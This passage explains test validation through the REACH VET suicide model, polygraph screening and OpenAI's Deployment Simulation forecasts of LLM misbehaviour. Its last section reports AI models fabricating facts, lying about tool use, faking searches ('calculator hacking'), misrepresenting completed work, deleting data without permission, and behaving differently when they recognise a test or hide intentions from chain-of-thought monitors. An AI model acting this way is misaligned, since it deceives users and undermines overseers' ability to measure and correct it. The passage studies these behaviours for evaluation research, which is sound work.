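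*Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment Suicide* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) reported the first evaluation, covering 173,313 people. The model flags people during a bad period, after which many improve anyway, so comparing patients before and after they were flagged would have been misleading. The researchers therefore applied the model to records from 2014 and 2015, which serve as a silent period because nobody had acted on those scores. In both periods, they also followed patients whose scores were in the 0.2% just below the threshold.

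| | Top 0.1% | Next 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share with a documented suicide attempt, 2014–2015 | −7 points | −3 points |
| The same, 2017–2018 | −10 points | −4 points |
| Suicides within six months, 2014–2015 | 92 of 36,602 (0.25%) | 86 of 47,110 (0.18%) |
| The same, 2017–2018 | 84 of 30,288 (0.28%) | 60 of 38,515 (0.16%) |

The first two rows compare the six months before a person entered the group with the six months after. Before the programme existed, attempts fell by 4 percentage points more in the top group than in the next one. Once it was running, they fell by 6 points more, so the estimated effect of the programme is 2 points. Adjusting for age and sex raised the estimate to 5 points, with an interval of 3 to 6. That change is surprisingly large for groups that hardly differed in age or sex, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Flagged patients also missed fewer appointments,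 had fewer psychiatric admissions and were more likely to get a new safety plan.

The evaluation found no effect on suicide deaths. During the programme, flagged patients died by suicide at nearly 1.8 times the rate of the next group, but they were at higher risk to begin with, so this difference doesn't mean that the outreach harmed them. The gap between the groups widened by 0.05 percentage points compared with 2014–2015, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.15.

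Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, extended the analysis to 266,246 observations and up to two years of follow-up. They compared the top group's suicide risk, relative to the next group's, before and during the programme. A during-to-before ratio below 1 would suggest that the programme prevents suicides.

| Follow-up | Suicides | Ratio (95% interval) |
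|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 566 | 1.18 (0.83 to 1.69) |
| 12 months | 841 | 1.25 (0.94 to 1.67) |
| 24 months | 904 | 0.92 (0.68 to 1.24) |

None of these results shows an effect in either direction, but all three intervals exclude the 50% reduction assumed in the running example. A smaller benefit remains possible, though Dent and colleagues estimate that detecting a 10% difference over a year would take about 1.4 million patients. They also acknowledge that the groups' underlying risks may have changed over time in ways they couldn't fully account for. They suggest that the programme may prevent attempts but not deaths because people who die by suicide tend to be older, are more often men and use more lethal methods.

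Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction*, tested the REACH VET model on five months of 2018, when the programme was already running. In an average month, 179 patients died by suicide within 30 days, and 3.4 of them were among the 6,276 flagged. The PPV was 0.054%, and the model missed 98.1% of the deaths. For attempts and deaths combined, the PPV was 5.2% and the model missed 85.5%.

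Harris and colleagues acknowledge that the programme may have prevented some events among flagged patients but, citing the 2021 evaluation, believe the effect was minimal. For deaths, their conclusion would hold even if the effect was large. If outreach had prevented half of the suicides in the flagged group, about 6.8 would have occurred in that group without it, and the model would still have missed about 96% of the total. Their assumption is weaker for attempts. They cite a 5% reduction, but the evaluation's adjusted estimate was a reduction of 5 percentage points over six months. That could be a substantial share of the attempts, so the model may predict attempts more accurately than it appears to.

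The share of flagged patients whom staff contacted also rose, from 32% in March 2017 to 61% in December 2018. Figures in McCarthy's slides, *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, imply that it was about 88% by September 2021. If contact halved a patient's risk, an unchanged model would have seemed to get worse as outreach improved, because its PPV would have been 16% too low at the first date, 30% at the second and 44% at the third.

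The health service introduced a new model, REACH VET 2.0, in June 2025. According to *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients with elevated suicide*, its developers used 650 predictors and data from 2016 to 2019 on more than 7 million veterans. For most of that time, the health service was already using the old model to choose patients for outreach. If the outreach prevented suicides, the new model could underestimate the risk of the patients who received it, unless the developers corrected for this. Any bias is probably small for deaths, since the evaluations found no effect on deaths and the programme flagged only one patient in a thousand each month.

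*Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that members of Congress want the department to use the programme more widely. If the programme expands gradually, choosing at random which facilities go first would allow a fairer comparison than was possible in either evaluation, and no patient would lose help they already receive.

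## When a validation carries over to a new setting

The REACH VET evaluations studied a model inside the health service that already used it. Organisations that adopt a screening test often have no such study of their own and rely on one from somewhere else. Their argument is that researchers validated the test there, so people can trust it here. A company that tests an AI model before release reasons in the same way when it expects the results to hold in ordinary use. The argument needs six premises:

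1. The target event is the same in both settings.
2. The relation between score and event is stable, so that a given score means the same thing in both settings, apart from any difference in base rates.
3. The people who take the test don't adapt to it.
4. The original researchers could observe events among people who tested negative as well as among those who tested positive.
5. They had enough independent cases and enough events.
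6. They knew how people responded to positive results, or could allow for it, and the same is true in the new setting.

If the original researchers couldn't see the missed events, counted only a few events, or didn't know how many the response had prevented, their figures may be wrong even for their own setting. The other premises concern whether correct figures still hold elsewhere. Suicide models, for example, do worse when the target event is death alone than when it includes attempts. Adaptation to the test is a separate premise because it often begins only once the test is in use. Smugglers who learn what an airport scanner detects can pack differently, though patients can't change their age to get a lower risk score.

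### Three kinds of change

A change in *case mix* means the new population has different proportions of each kind of person, but people with the same recorded characteristics have the same risk as before. A change in *base rate*, in the narrow sense used here, means the event becomes more or less common while the test keeps its sensitivity and specificity. When the *relation between score and event* changes, a score that used to indicate a high risk may now indicate an average one, and a difference in base rates doesn't explain why. Statisticians call a change in case mix *covariate shift* and a change in the relation *concept shift*.

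Suppose four new clinics, each with 100,000 patients, adopt the test from the running example, along with its predicted risks of 1.6% after a positive result and 0.021% after a negative one.

| What is different at the new clinic | Events predicted | Events observed | Positives: predicted, observed | Negatives: predicted, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case mix: 10,000 people test positive | 177 | 177 | 158, 158 | 19, 19 |
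| Base rate: the event is twice as common | 101 | 200 | 81, 160 | 20, 40 |
| Base rate and relation: the event is twice as common and sensitivity is 40% | 100 | 200 | 80, 80 | 20, 120 |
| Relation: the test flags people at random | 100 | 100 | 80, 5 | 20, 95 |

The total number of events matches the prediction at two of these clinics. Every prediction is right at one of them, but the test has become useless at the other, where its errors among the positives and the negatives cancel out. The totals also don't distinguish the two clinics with 200 events. Counting the people who test positive wouldn't reveal the change either, since the clinic with 40% sensitivity flags 5,070 people, almost the same as the original 5,075.

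### What each change requires

At the clinic with a different case mix, the predicted risks need no correction, but the sensitivity rises to 89% and the specificity falls to 90%. Researchers can calculate these changes in advance by reweighting the original data. They weight each person by the share of people with the same test result at the new clinic, divided by that share in the original study. The weight is 10% / 5.075%, or 1.97, for positives and 0.95 for negatives. The original 80 events among positives then count as 158, and the 20 among negatives count as 19.

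Reweighting requires the characteristics of the new patients but not their outcomes. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (2021) examines how to adapt a model, or estimate its performance, for a population with no outcome data or too few events. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) gives two conditions for such weights. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, the outcome must not depend on which population they belong to. Every combination of characteristics in the new population must also have had some chance of appearing in the original one. If the original study had no patients over 80, for example, it has nobody who can be given more weight to represent that group. Researchers can check the second condition from patient records, but checking the first requires outcomes from the new population.

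The odds correction described earlier is exact at the clinic where only the base rate doubled. It raises the predicted risk after a positive result to 3.1%, which matches 160 events among 5,150 positives. *Minding non-collapsibility of odds ratios when recalibrating risk prediction models* (2021) describes a case in which Janssen and colleagues applied a model of pain after surgery, developed on patients with an average risk of 62.0%, to a sample with an average risk of 36.1%. Adjusting the intercept greatly improved the calibration.

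The same correction would fail at the clinic where sensitivity had also fallen to 40%. It would predict about 160 events among the positives, where 80 occur, and 40 among the negatives, where 120 occur. Reweighting the original data could not fix this, because those data contain no information about how the score relates to the event at the new clinic. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) lists different standards of care, closer follow-up and unmeasured biological differences as possible causes of such changes in medicine.

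The clinic therefore needs to collect new outcomes and count them separately at different scores. Ten events would be enough to reveal a fall in sensitivity this large, because a test that still found 80% of events would have less than a 1% chance of finding four or fewer out of ten. Reliably detecting a fall from 80% to 70% would take more than a hundred events.

Knowing whether the measured characteristics cause the outcome or result from it can help researchers predict which figures will carry over. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) distinguishes prognosis from diagnosis. In prognosis, characteristics such as age often contribute to the later event. A different mix of patients then changes how common those characteristics are but not the risk for patients with the same characteristics, so the predicted risks should carry over. In diagnosis,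 the disease produces the signs that the test measures. A different mix of patients then changes how common the disease is but not the signs seen in sick and healthy people, so the sensitivity and specificity should carry over. If a third factor influences both the signs and the outcome and differs between settings, neither the predicted risks nor the sensitivity and specificity can be relied on to carry over.

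### The polygraph

The polygraph is a well-documented case of a test that moved from one use to another. It records a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance while they answer yes-or-no questions. If the person responds more strongly to questions about the matter under investigation than to other questions, the examiner treats this as a sign of deception. Police use the test to investigate known crimes. In 1999, the US Department of Energy, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, established a programme to screen employees for espionage and sabotage. It then asked for a scientific review, which became the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003).

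*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* based its estimates of accuracy on 57 studies. All of them tested people about specific incidents, usually mock crimes staged by the researchers, though four also included general questions like those in a screening interview. The report concluded that, in tests about specific incidents, polygraphs could tell lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection" among people untrained in beating the test.

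To show what would happen in screening, it imagined a test with a C index of 0.90, which it considered better than a real polygraph could achieve. It applied this test to 10,000 employees, 10 of whom were spies:

| | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Threshold set to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

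With the threshold set to catch most spies, 200 loyal employees fail for every spy who fails. With the other threshold, about 20 loyal employees fail for every spy who fails, but eight of the ten spies pass. The committee called this an unacceptable choice between falsely suspecting too many loyal employees and missing too many serious threats. It concluded that the test was not accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen employees in federal agencies.

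When the threshold is set to limit false alarms, a negative result also provides little reassurance. Passing the test lowers an employee's chance of being a spy only from 0.10% to 0.08%. Yet the National Research Council found that security officials widely believed passing "cleared" a person. Some agencies gave full access to secrets to new employees who had passed but whose background checks were incomplete.

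The table is based on the assumption that the test is as accurate in screening as elsewhere, so it shows only the effect of a low base rate. Among 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, the same test, set to catch most deceivers, would have a PPV of 83%, compared with 0.5% among the employees. The doubts about the six premises are more serious.

### Which premises hold for the polygraph?

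A strong response probably means something different in screening than in the investigation of a specific event. An investigator can ask whether someone planted a particular bomb, but a screening examiner has to ask something like whether the person has ever given classified information to someone unauthorised. The National Research Council gives the example of an employee who once carried a badly wrapped secret report out of a secure area for a minute. That memory might cause a strong response in one person and none in another.

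The committee therefore judged that accuracy was almost certainly lower in screening than in criminal investigations. It based this judgment mainly on how the test works. The four simulated screening studies found accuracy in the same range as the other laboratory studies. The only evidence from real screening was one flawed field study, whose results were consistent with lower accuracy.

When nobody has measured a test's accuracy in a new setting, a good theory of how it works can provide some confidence. The committee compares the polygraph with the X-ray machines at airports. Because physicists know how different materials appear on an X-ray, they can predict whether a machine will detect an object hidden in a new way. The polygraph has no comparable theory, since anxiety about the test can produce the same responses as lying.

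It was also unclear what the test was meant to detect. Of the first 2,000 people tested at the Department of Energy, 85 showed a significant response, admitted to a minor security infraction and were allowed to keep working. If the programme was looking for spies, all 85 were false positives, assuming none of them was hiding something worse. Some officials counted them as correct results. But officials had told the committee that almost everyone with a security clearance has committed some minor infraction. If all 2,000 had done so, the test would have found only about 4% of them. Officials could call the test highly accurate only by counting minor infractions among people who failed and ignoring them among people who passed.

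Spies have a strong incentive to learn how to beat a polygraph. People can change all the responses it measures, by physical or mental effort, and some laboratory studies suggest that this can fool an examiner. A study of untrained volunteers can't show how well the test detects someone who works for a foreign intelligence service. If training allowed half of the eight spies caught in the table to pass, the test would catch only four of the ten spies and still fail 1,598 loyal employees.

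Agencies also can't count the spies who pass, because most of what they know about undetected spies comes from those they catch later. The committee guessed at the base rate from the one major spy caught among the perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history. Even if there had been ten spies among them, a study would need about a million agents to include 100 spies.

Finally, the response to a positive result changes what investigators learn. They question people more closely after a failed test, so they hear more admissions from them. An applicant who fails may not get the job, and then has no chance to betray the agency's secrets. The committee suggested comparing scores with later security violations among applicants whom agencies hired, but knew of no study that had done so.

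### Deterrence and admissions

Supporters of the polygraph reply that it is useful whether or not it detects lies accurately. McSlarrow (2003), then deputy secretary of energy, made this case to the US Senate in *Department of Energy Polygraph Policy*. He testified that other agencies' polygraph screening had exposed applicants sent by foreign governments and led employees to admit passing secrets to foreign intelligence officers. He also argued that the department could treat a failed test like an anonymous tip, which investigators follow up without assuming it is true. He conceded that false positives were a serious problem and that nobody knew the ratio of true to false positives.

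The committee had also recommended that agencies, if they used the test at all, treat a positive result only as a reason for further investigation. This protects loyal employees from losing their jobs because of a test result alone, but it doesn't help detect spies who pass. In the committee's example, the odds that someone who fails at the stricter threshold is a spy are 1 to 200, so the investigation would need a likelihood ratio of 200 to raise the probability to one half. Medicine often has a more accurate second test, but the committee knew of none to follow a polygraph.

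Admissions are real benefits, but they don't show that the polygraph works. In a *bogus pipeline* experiment, researchers connect people to a machine that does nothing and tell them it detects lies. In one such study, researchers had given students information in advance about how to answer a classroom test. Of those connected to the fake machine, 13 out of 20 admitted this, compared with 1 out of 20 of those questioned without it. The National Research Council adds that if the polygraph's successes depend on fear of detection, it will fail with well-trained spies who know its limits. Some admissions may also be false. In another experiment, researchers showed innocent people a fake chart with a strong response to a question about a minor theft, and 17% confessed to it.

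Better data could settle part of this dispute. Agencies could question a random sample of people who passed as if they had failed, then compare how often they and the people who actually failed admit something. They could also compare real examinations with ones in which the chart is somebody else's and neither the examiner nor the employee knows. If both kinds of examination produced equally many admissions, the measurements would add nothing to the interview. Investigators would have to confirm the admissions independently and record whether each came before the test or in response to the chart. The agencies the committee asked did not record this.

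Deterrence is harder to measure. The committee heard that John Walker, a US Navy officer who spied for the Soviet Union, had instructions to refuse any promotion that would require a polygraph test. If the story is true, the test kept him out of some posts, but he adapted to it and went on spying. A trial that randomly chose which offices would use the test, then compared the violations investigators discovered by other means, would provide stronger evidence. But spies are too rare for such a trial to measure the effect on espionage. If testing halved the number of spies, 10,000 untested employees would include about ten and 10,000 tested employees about five, a difference that could easily be due to chance even if investigators found every spy. The trial could measure the effect on minor violations, but that might be a poor guide to the effect on espionage. It should also count the people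 who resign or decide not to apply because of the test.

The Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006) ended general polygraph screening without specific cause. The department kept random testing of some employees, to deter misconduct, and testing in investigations of specific incidents. It reasoned that it could not abandon the polygraph entirely because Congress had required a polygraph programme. To support random testing, it cited the committee's view that unpredictable tests probably deter people more than tests at fixed intervals. The committee had also written that there was no direct scientific evidence on the polygraph's value as a deterrent.

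### Carrying over the method

Applying a test's published sensitivity, specificity or predicted risks in a new setting requires all six premises to hold. Repeating the validation there, with the steps described earlier, requires much less. Researchers measure how scores relate to later events in the new setting, so they don't have to assume that the relationship is the same as it was elsewhere. If people have learned to beat the test, the additional missed events will be counted.

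Validating a test in a new setting requires enough independent cases and events, and researchers must be able to observe outcomes, including among people who tested negative. Finland's register of deaths met these requirements for OxMIS, so researchers could see which predictions were accurate there and which were too high. If staff act on positive results, such a study measures the risk under current care. Estimating the risk without that action requires one of the designs described earlier.

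The National Research Council proposed something similar for the polygraph, asking agencies to document each examination carefully and link it to the person's background and to what happened afterwards. This could work for common security violations if agencies looked equally hard for them among people who passed and people who failed, but there would probably never be enough cases of espionage. The committee estimated that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for 15 years, would probably have passed three polygraph tests during that time. A study with a five-year follow-up window that began early in his career would have counted him as correctly cleared.

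## Predicted and observed rates of misbehaviour in released AI models

A company that runs a chatbot can record every reply, including those no test flagged, and can collect hundreds of thousands of cases within weeks. It can therefore forecast how often a new AI model will misbehave, release the model, and count how often it does. Polygraph screening lacks this check because nobody can count the spies who pass the test.

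OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has tested a method called *Deployment Simulation* for forecasting how often its models will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compare its forecasts with *production rates*, the rates at which given behaviours are detected in a model's real use after release. The target event is a reply that breaks OpenAI's content rules or contains other misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user, whether or not harm follows.

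### Replaying real conversations

The method has five steps:

1. Researchers take a random sample of real conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. A *grader*, which is another AI model with written instructions, labels each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it labels is the forecast. Researchers then freeze the forecasts and the grader's instructions.
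5. After the release, the same grader labels replies from the new model's real conversations, and researchers compare the two rates.

For example, if the grader finds hateful content in 25 of 100,000 simulated replies, the forecast is 25 per 100,000. The grader labels every reply in both samples, so there is no verification bias.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done.

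The sample covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, company accounts, conversations with attached files, and use through other companies' software. The production rates may differ for those uses, particularly if people who want to hide what they are doing prefer temporary chats.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues publicly registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. This was after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, so knowledge of the outcomes couldn't have influenced the new forecasts.

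The study compared the simulation with two simpler forecasting methods. One used OpenAI's *challenging prompts*, a set of real user messages that had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that each production rate would match the previous model's.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The table shows eight of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | O/E ratio |
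|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 0.7 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |

Across all 20 categories, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5. Forecasts for the 11 categories of disallowed content were too low overall, with a combined 222 cases predicted per 100,000 replies and 312 observed, an O/E ratio of 1.4.

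The simulation did best at predicting the direction of large changes. The challenging prompts cover nine categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the production rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts in 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were in extremism, where no model had failed any prompt, so that method predicted no change. In the other 14 comparisons, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times.

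A developer can't know before a release which rates will change a lot, so the score of 12 out of 13 overstates how useful the method is for decisions. The cases where the simulation predicted a large change are more informative. The published figures include 12 of these, and the predicted direction was right in 10. That is still good evidence that a large predicted change deserves attention.

Predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 combinations of category and release. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so almost any sensible forecast would correlate strongly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. The two forecasts also had about the same typical error.

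The registered test found no support for the hypothesis that the simulation predicts better than assuming the same rate as the last model. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed count. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. To judge the role of chance, they reversed the sign of the difference between the two forecasts' scores in every possible combination of categories. In 66% of the combinations, the simulation did at least as well on average as in the actual results (p = 0.66).

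This score gives most weight to common behaviours, so a few categories decided the result. The simulation would have had the better average if the fabricated facts category had been excluded. It would have done much worse without the category for lying about tools, where it correctly predicted a threefold rise. The simulation was more accurate than the previous model's rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This is partly because the previous model's rate is a forecast of no change, which is bound to be wrong when a rate changes a lot.

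The simulation outperformed the challenging prompts in a similar test (p = 0.047), with a better score in 6 of 9 categories. Williams and colleagues don't present this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the challenging-prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

### Calculator hacking

The largest error concerned *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the grader found 35.2. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so a developer who trusted the forecast would have expected the rate to fall to less than a sixth of that, but it more than tripled. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

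Calculator hacking provides the best evidence that simulations can reveal new problems. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit of a simulated release would have found it beforehand. This result is retrospective and concerns one fairly common behaviour.

The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misaligned behaviour, which supports the registered hypothesis that none would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies. The reasoning resembles the rule of three. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. The conclusion depends on the audit never missing a behaviour that appears at least 10 times, which the study didn't test directly.

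### Is the error in the prompts or in the simulation?

A forecast can fail because users send different messages to the new model, or because the simulated model behaves differently from the released one. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations as well as GPT-5.2's. The total error is then the product of two factors:

forecast / observed = (forecast / rate on GPT-5.4's own prompts) × (rate on GPT-5.4's own prompts / observed)

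The first factor compares two simulations of the same model that differ only in the conversations, so it measures the effect of the change in the mix of prompts. The second compares a simulation with real use of the same model, so it measures the effect of the difference in environment. The two errors can partly or fully cancel. For example, a simulation that produces half as many cases as real use would still give the right forecast if the old prompts elicited twice as many cases as the new ones.

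The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. The environment therefore accounts for at least an eightfold error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service. They have since fixed that software. In its *system card* for GPT-5.6, a document describing the model's safety tests, OpenAI still reports a median error of 1.5 when GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, and some of the errors were too large to be due to chance.

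Errors caused by the mix of prompts may be harder to remove. Rates of misbehaviour in production typically varied more from week to week within one release than from one model to the next, although OpenAI also adjusted its models during those weeks. This suggests using prompts from the most recent weeks. But recent conversations can't represent how people will use abilities the old model lacked, so the forecasts could be much worse after a major change in a model's abilities.

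The environment is hardest to reproduce for *agents*, models that carry out long tasks by running programs, editing files and sending requests over a network. Letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore used another model to generate plausible tool responses. When this simulator had only basic information, GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated version for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. The rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the simulator also had the original conversation, a copy of the code, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services.

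Some evidence suggests that such forecasts hold up in real use. OpenAI's simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 would take actions users would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of real use by OpenAI employees found an increase of similar size. However, some of the conversations replayed in the simulation came from an early version of GPT-5.6, which made this an easier test than forecasting from the old model's conversations alone.

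### Models that can tell a test from real use

A model that can recognise a test may behave better during it than after release. According to OpenAI, models' awareness of being tested has already affected some evaluation results. This kind of adaptation, which also undermines the polygraph, is a strong reason to use real conversations.

Williams and colleagues measured the difference with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify each conversation as real use or a test. They also searched the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before replying, for statements that it was being tested for misbehaviour and, separately, for any reasoning about how people oversee or grade it.

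| Share of conversations | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9 to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions being tested for misbehaviour | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2 to 26.8% in tests of behaviour, none found in tests of ability |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8 to 76% |

The simulation removes nearly all of the very large gap between traditional tests and real use. Much of that gap comes from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. The false alarms in real use mostly involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

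The first measure shows whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it suspects one unprompted. On the other two measures, rates were lower in the simulation than in real use. The second row corresponds to about 54 real conversations and 21 simulated ones, too large a difference to be due to chance. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one commenter attributes the difference to tool errors and other unexpected events, which can make a model suspect a test.

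These results are for GPT-5.2 and may not hold for newer models. The newsletter Transformer reported in September 2026 that references to being tested appear much more often in GPT-6 Astra's outputs than in GPT-5.6's. It also reported that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found its tests less useful as a result.

### Public conversations instead of private ones

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Its creators gathered them in 2023 and 2024 by offering people free access to older versions of ChatGPT if they agreed to have their conversations published.

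For each of three models, the researchers replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the results with production rates. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, versus 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour, they were right 64% of the time, which is better than guessing but too unreliable to settle a close comparison.

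*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. Forecast rates had a correlation of 0.65 with production rates, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11. When GPT-5.1 continued old WildChat conversations, it also showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use, although the models in the original conversations didn't do this. Continuing old conversations with a new model can therefore reveal new faults.

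WildChat did much worse for six agent-related categories, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. Its conversations seldom include the long tasks in which such failures arise. About two thirds of those in the sample have at most two user messages.

Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these six categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all eight categories of misalignment, since the six make up most of the eight. The two figures may come from different ways of averaging or of handling behaviours with no observed cases. A separate statistical comparison also found significantly larger errors for the six, so predictions are probably less accurate for these categories, though it is unclear by how much.

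Companies usually don't publish a model's full chain of thought, which is another obstacle for outsiders. When the grader couldn't read it, the average error for the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to judge without seeing the model's reasoning, roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. The ranking closely matched one from Petri, a set of artificial test conversations developed by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. But the two methods may agree because both mainly detect common faults. Sheahan and Carroll also acknowledge that their judge could favour OpenAI's models. They got nearly the same order with a different judge, but it was also an OpenAI model. Without private data from the other companies, they could compare their results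 with production rates only for OpenAI's models.

### When the same grader measures both rates

All these comparisons use the same grader before and after release, so any mistakes it makes affect both rates. Agreement between the rates therefore doesn't show that either is accurate.

Suppose 10 in 100,000 replies are bad and the grader flags all of them, but it also wrongly flags 1 in every 10,000 good replies. These false positives add about 10 per 100,000, which doubles the measured rate even though the grader's specificity is 99.99%.

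Shared mistakes can also make a poor forecast look better than it is. In the next table, the true rate of bad replies is 5 per 100,000 in the simulation and 20 per 100,000 in the released model.

| | Simulation, per 100,000 | Real use, per 100,000 | O/E ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| Grader adds 10 false positives per 100,000 | 15 | 30 | 2 |
| Grader misses half of the bad replies | 2.5 | 10 | 4 |

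The grader's false positives halve the apparent error in the predicted rate. If the grader misses half the cases, the ratio of predicted to observed rates stays the same, but the true rate of misbehaviour is twice the measured rate. Comparing the predicted and observed rates is still useful for finding faults in the simulation, since the grader's mistakes are unlikely to create a large difference between otherwise similar samples.

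The Rogan–Gladen estimator could correct the measured rates, but only with a very precise estimate of the false-positive rate. Even if the grader made no mistakes on 300,000 good replies, the upper bound on that rate would be 1 in 100,000. People can much more easily check the replies that the grader flags. At a measured rate of 20 per 100,000, the grader would flag about 140 of the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, few enough for people to read them all and calculate the PPV. Finding the bad replies that the grader missed is harder and requires a large random sample of the unflagged conversations.

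Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier system cards, but acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI adds that the judge for fabricated facts has a lower positive predictive value. That category decided the comparison with the previous model's rate.

The graders for misalignment also depend on the chain of thought. If a new model leaves its intentions out of its written reasoning, the forecast and the measured production rate will both fall, and they may still agree perfectly. Transformer reported that Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher who worked on Deployment Simulation, was deeply worried that chains of thought were becoming less useful for monitoring.

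Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6. Astra may have behaved better, or its misbehaviour may have been harder to detect from its reasoning. Reviewers could investigate by reading a random sample of its actions without relying on its reasoning.

### OpenAI checks its own forecasts

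OpenAI built the models, the simulation and the graders. It also selected the conversations and measured the outcomes. Outsiders can read the registered forecasts and the published rates, but they can't examine the conversations or repeat the measurement.

In the study by Williams and colleagues, the registered rate of fabricated facts for GPT-5.2 was 74 per 100,000 because somebody had copied the number incorrectly; the correct rate was 267.7. The mistake made the forecast "same rate as the last model" look much worse than it was. The p-value for the comparison with that forecast was 0.64 with the March forecasts and 0.20 with the April ones, then rose to 0.66 after the correction. The team found and disclosed the error themselves, although it had favoured their method. An outside auditor with access to the data could look for errors that the team didn't notice.

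After publishing its forecasts for GPT-5.5, OpenAI changed the simulation so much that it couldn't compare them fairly with production rates. A developer could avoid this by keeping the original software and graders until the follow-up is complete and running any improved version alongside them.

In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI predicted that the model would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than an earlier model and conceal uncertainty 10% less often. Both changes are smaller than the simulations' median error, a factor of 1.5. OpenAI compared simulations of the two models, so errors common to both should cancel, but nobody knows how completely. It also used a 10% significance level without correcting for multiple comparisons, so about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed.

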